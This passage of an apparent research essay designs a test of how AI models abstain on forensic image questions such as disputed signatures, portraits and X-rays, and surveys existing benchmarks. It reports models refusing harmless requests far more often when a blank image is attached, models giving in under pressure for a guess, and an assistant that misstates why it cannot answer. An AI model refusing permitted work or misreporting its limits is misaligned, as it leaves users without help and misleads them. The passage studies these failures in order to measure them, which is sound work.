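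The researchers measured each model's refusal threshold with the signal detection formula for response bias, treating a refusal as the "yes" answer. The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 40 to 74 percent, while one version of LLaVA-1.5's refusals of harmful requests fell from 62 to 29 percent. InternVL3.5-8B became looser with reasoning off and stricter with it on. An ordinary photo had much the same effect as the blank image in most settings, but neutral text of the same length mostly did not.

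These were safety refusals by open models, so the size of the effect on forensic questions is unknown, as is whether the leading assistants show it. But the effect could easily mislead a tester. Suppose a model declines 30 percent of questions about a signature when no image is attached and 60 percent when the image is blank. The tester might conclude that the model noticed the image was blank, even though any attached picture would have had the same effect. To rule this out, the tester also needs to send each question with the right image and with an unrelated photo. Sending a few requests that have nothing to do with images, with and without a blank picture, would show whether images change the model's refusals in general.

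### A test for forensic questions

A usable test would cover several domains, such as portraits, news photos, essays, signatures and X-rays. Each domain needs four kinds of item:

| Item | Example | What a good reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| One the model can judge | A portrait of a kind that it has judged well | A verdict and how strong it is |
| One it can't judge | A sharp X-ray of a kind that it reads badly | No verdict, and an admission that it is weak at the task |
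| Missing or useless evidence | A failed upload, or a signature too blurred to compare | No verdict, and what is missing |
| Wrong evidence | Last year's X-ray with a question about this year's fall | No verdict, and what doesn't match |

The items that belong in the first two rows vary by model. The tester first makes the model give a verdict on every item several times, then calculates error rates for groups such as sharp portraits or compressed ones, as when choosing labels for training. The tester also decides beforehand what error rate is acceptable for each kind of verdict. The tester then gives the model new items from the same groups, in new conversations where it is free to decline. A verdict is unsupported if the model's error rate for that group was too high, and a refusal is a false abstention if the error rate was acceptable.

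The tester can use equal numbers of real and fake photos, even though users send fewer fakes, as long as each photo gets its own conversation so that the model can't learn how common fakes are in the test. The tester can then measure verdicts and refusals separately for real and fake photos, and calculate the results for a mix with 5 or 25 percent fakes. The story around a photo affects how likely it is to be fake, so "my cousin sent me this" and "this is all over X" should each have a suitable mix. The test still needs many photos, because even 300 real photos without a false alarm would only show that the true false alarm rate is probably below 1 percent.

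Test questions should look like what users type, such as "is this real??" or "did she sign this". Telling the model to act as a careful forensic examiner tests what it can do with good instructions. Testers should also use the consumer app where possible, because models can seem more cautious through the developer interface.

Some conversations should continue after the first refusal. The user might write "just give me your best guess", then "I won't hold you to it". If the model then gives a verdict on the disputed will, it fails. A model could pass this part by never changing its answer, so in other conversations the user should give it a good reason to change, such as additional genuine signatures.

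Asking the same question several times on one day shows how much the answers vary by chance. Asking it again a month later shows whether an update has changed the answers, as may have happened with answers about the X-rays in the Turkish study. The later round should also include new questions, in case the old ones have entered the model's training data.

Graders should score the verdict, the stated limit and the suggested next step separately. Suppose an X-ray fails to upload and the assistant replies, "I can't tell whether it's broken because the image is too blurry. Please see a doctor." The assistant is right to give no verdict, but the limit it states is false because it received no image, and it doesn't tell the user to send the file again. A grader that recorded only whether the assistant abstained would give this reply full marks. If an assistant declines to assess a chest X-ray but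 then says the lungs are clear, that should count as a verdict. If an AI does the grading, people should check a sample of all three scores.

### What existing benchmarks cover

Existing tests cover many of these parts, but mostly with other kinds of questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), for example, pairs each task that an AI agent should decline with one that it should carry out. One of its scores counts only the pairs in which the agent succeeded at the task it should carry out, which separates restraint from lack of skill. Hasanov and colleagues tested their steering method on MM-UPD, an image benchmark that pairs solvable questions with unsolvable versions.

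| Part of the test | Where it exists | What is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Paired items, with and without a valid answer | Wilcox and colleagues, MM-UPD | Items that are clear but beyond the model's skill |
| Missing or wrong evidence | Asadi and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues, *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* | Signatures and disputed photos |
| Needless refusals | *DeclineCraft*, Zhou and colleagues | A check on whether the model could have answered reliably |
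| Skill measured apart from restraint | *AgentAbstain*, Kalai and colleagues | Forensic verdicts |
| Casual questions | NewsGuard | Real videos as well as fakes |
| Repeats over time | Aydogan and colleagues | Newer models and other domains |
| Realistic base rates | Apparently none | All of it |
| Pressure for a guess | Apparently none | All of it |
| Separate grades for limit and next step | Zhou and colleagues, for the reason only | A grade for the next step |

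A developer could build a first version of the test from existing material. Kim and colleagues' portrait test has 198 images with known origins. The developer could ask about each one in four ways: casually, with a demand for a verdict, with a blank picture in place of the portrait, and with an unrelated photo in its place. That makes 792 conversations, or 2,376 if each runs three times. The portraits have been online since 2025, so the developer would need new ones before trusting a good score. Genuine and forged signatures would take much longer to collect.
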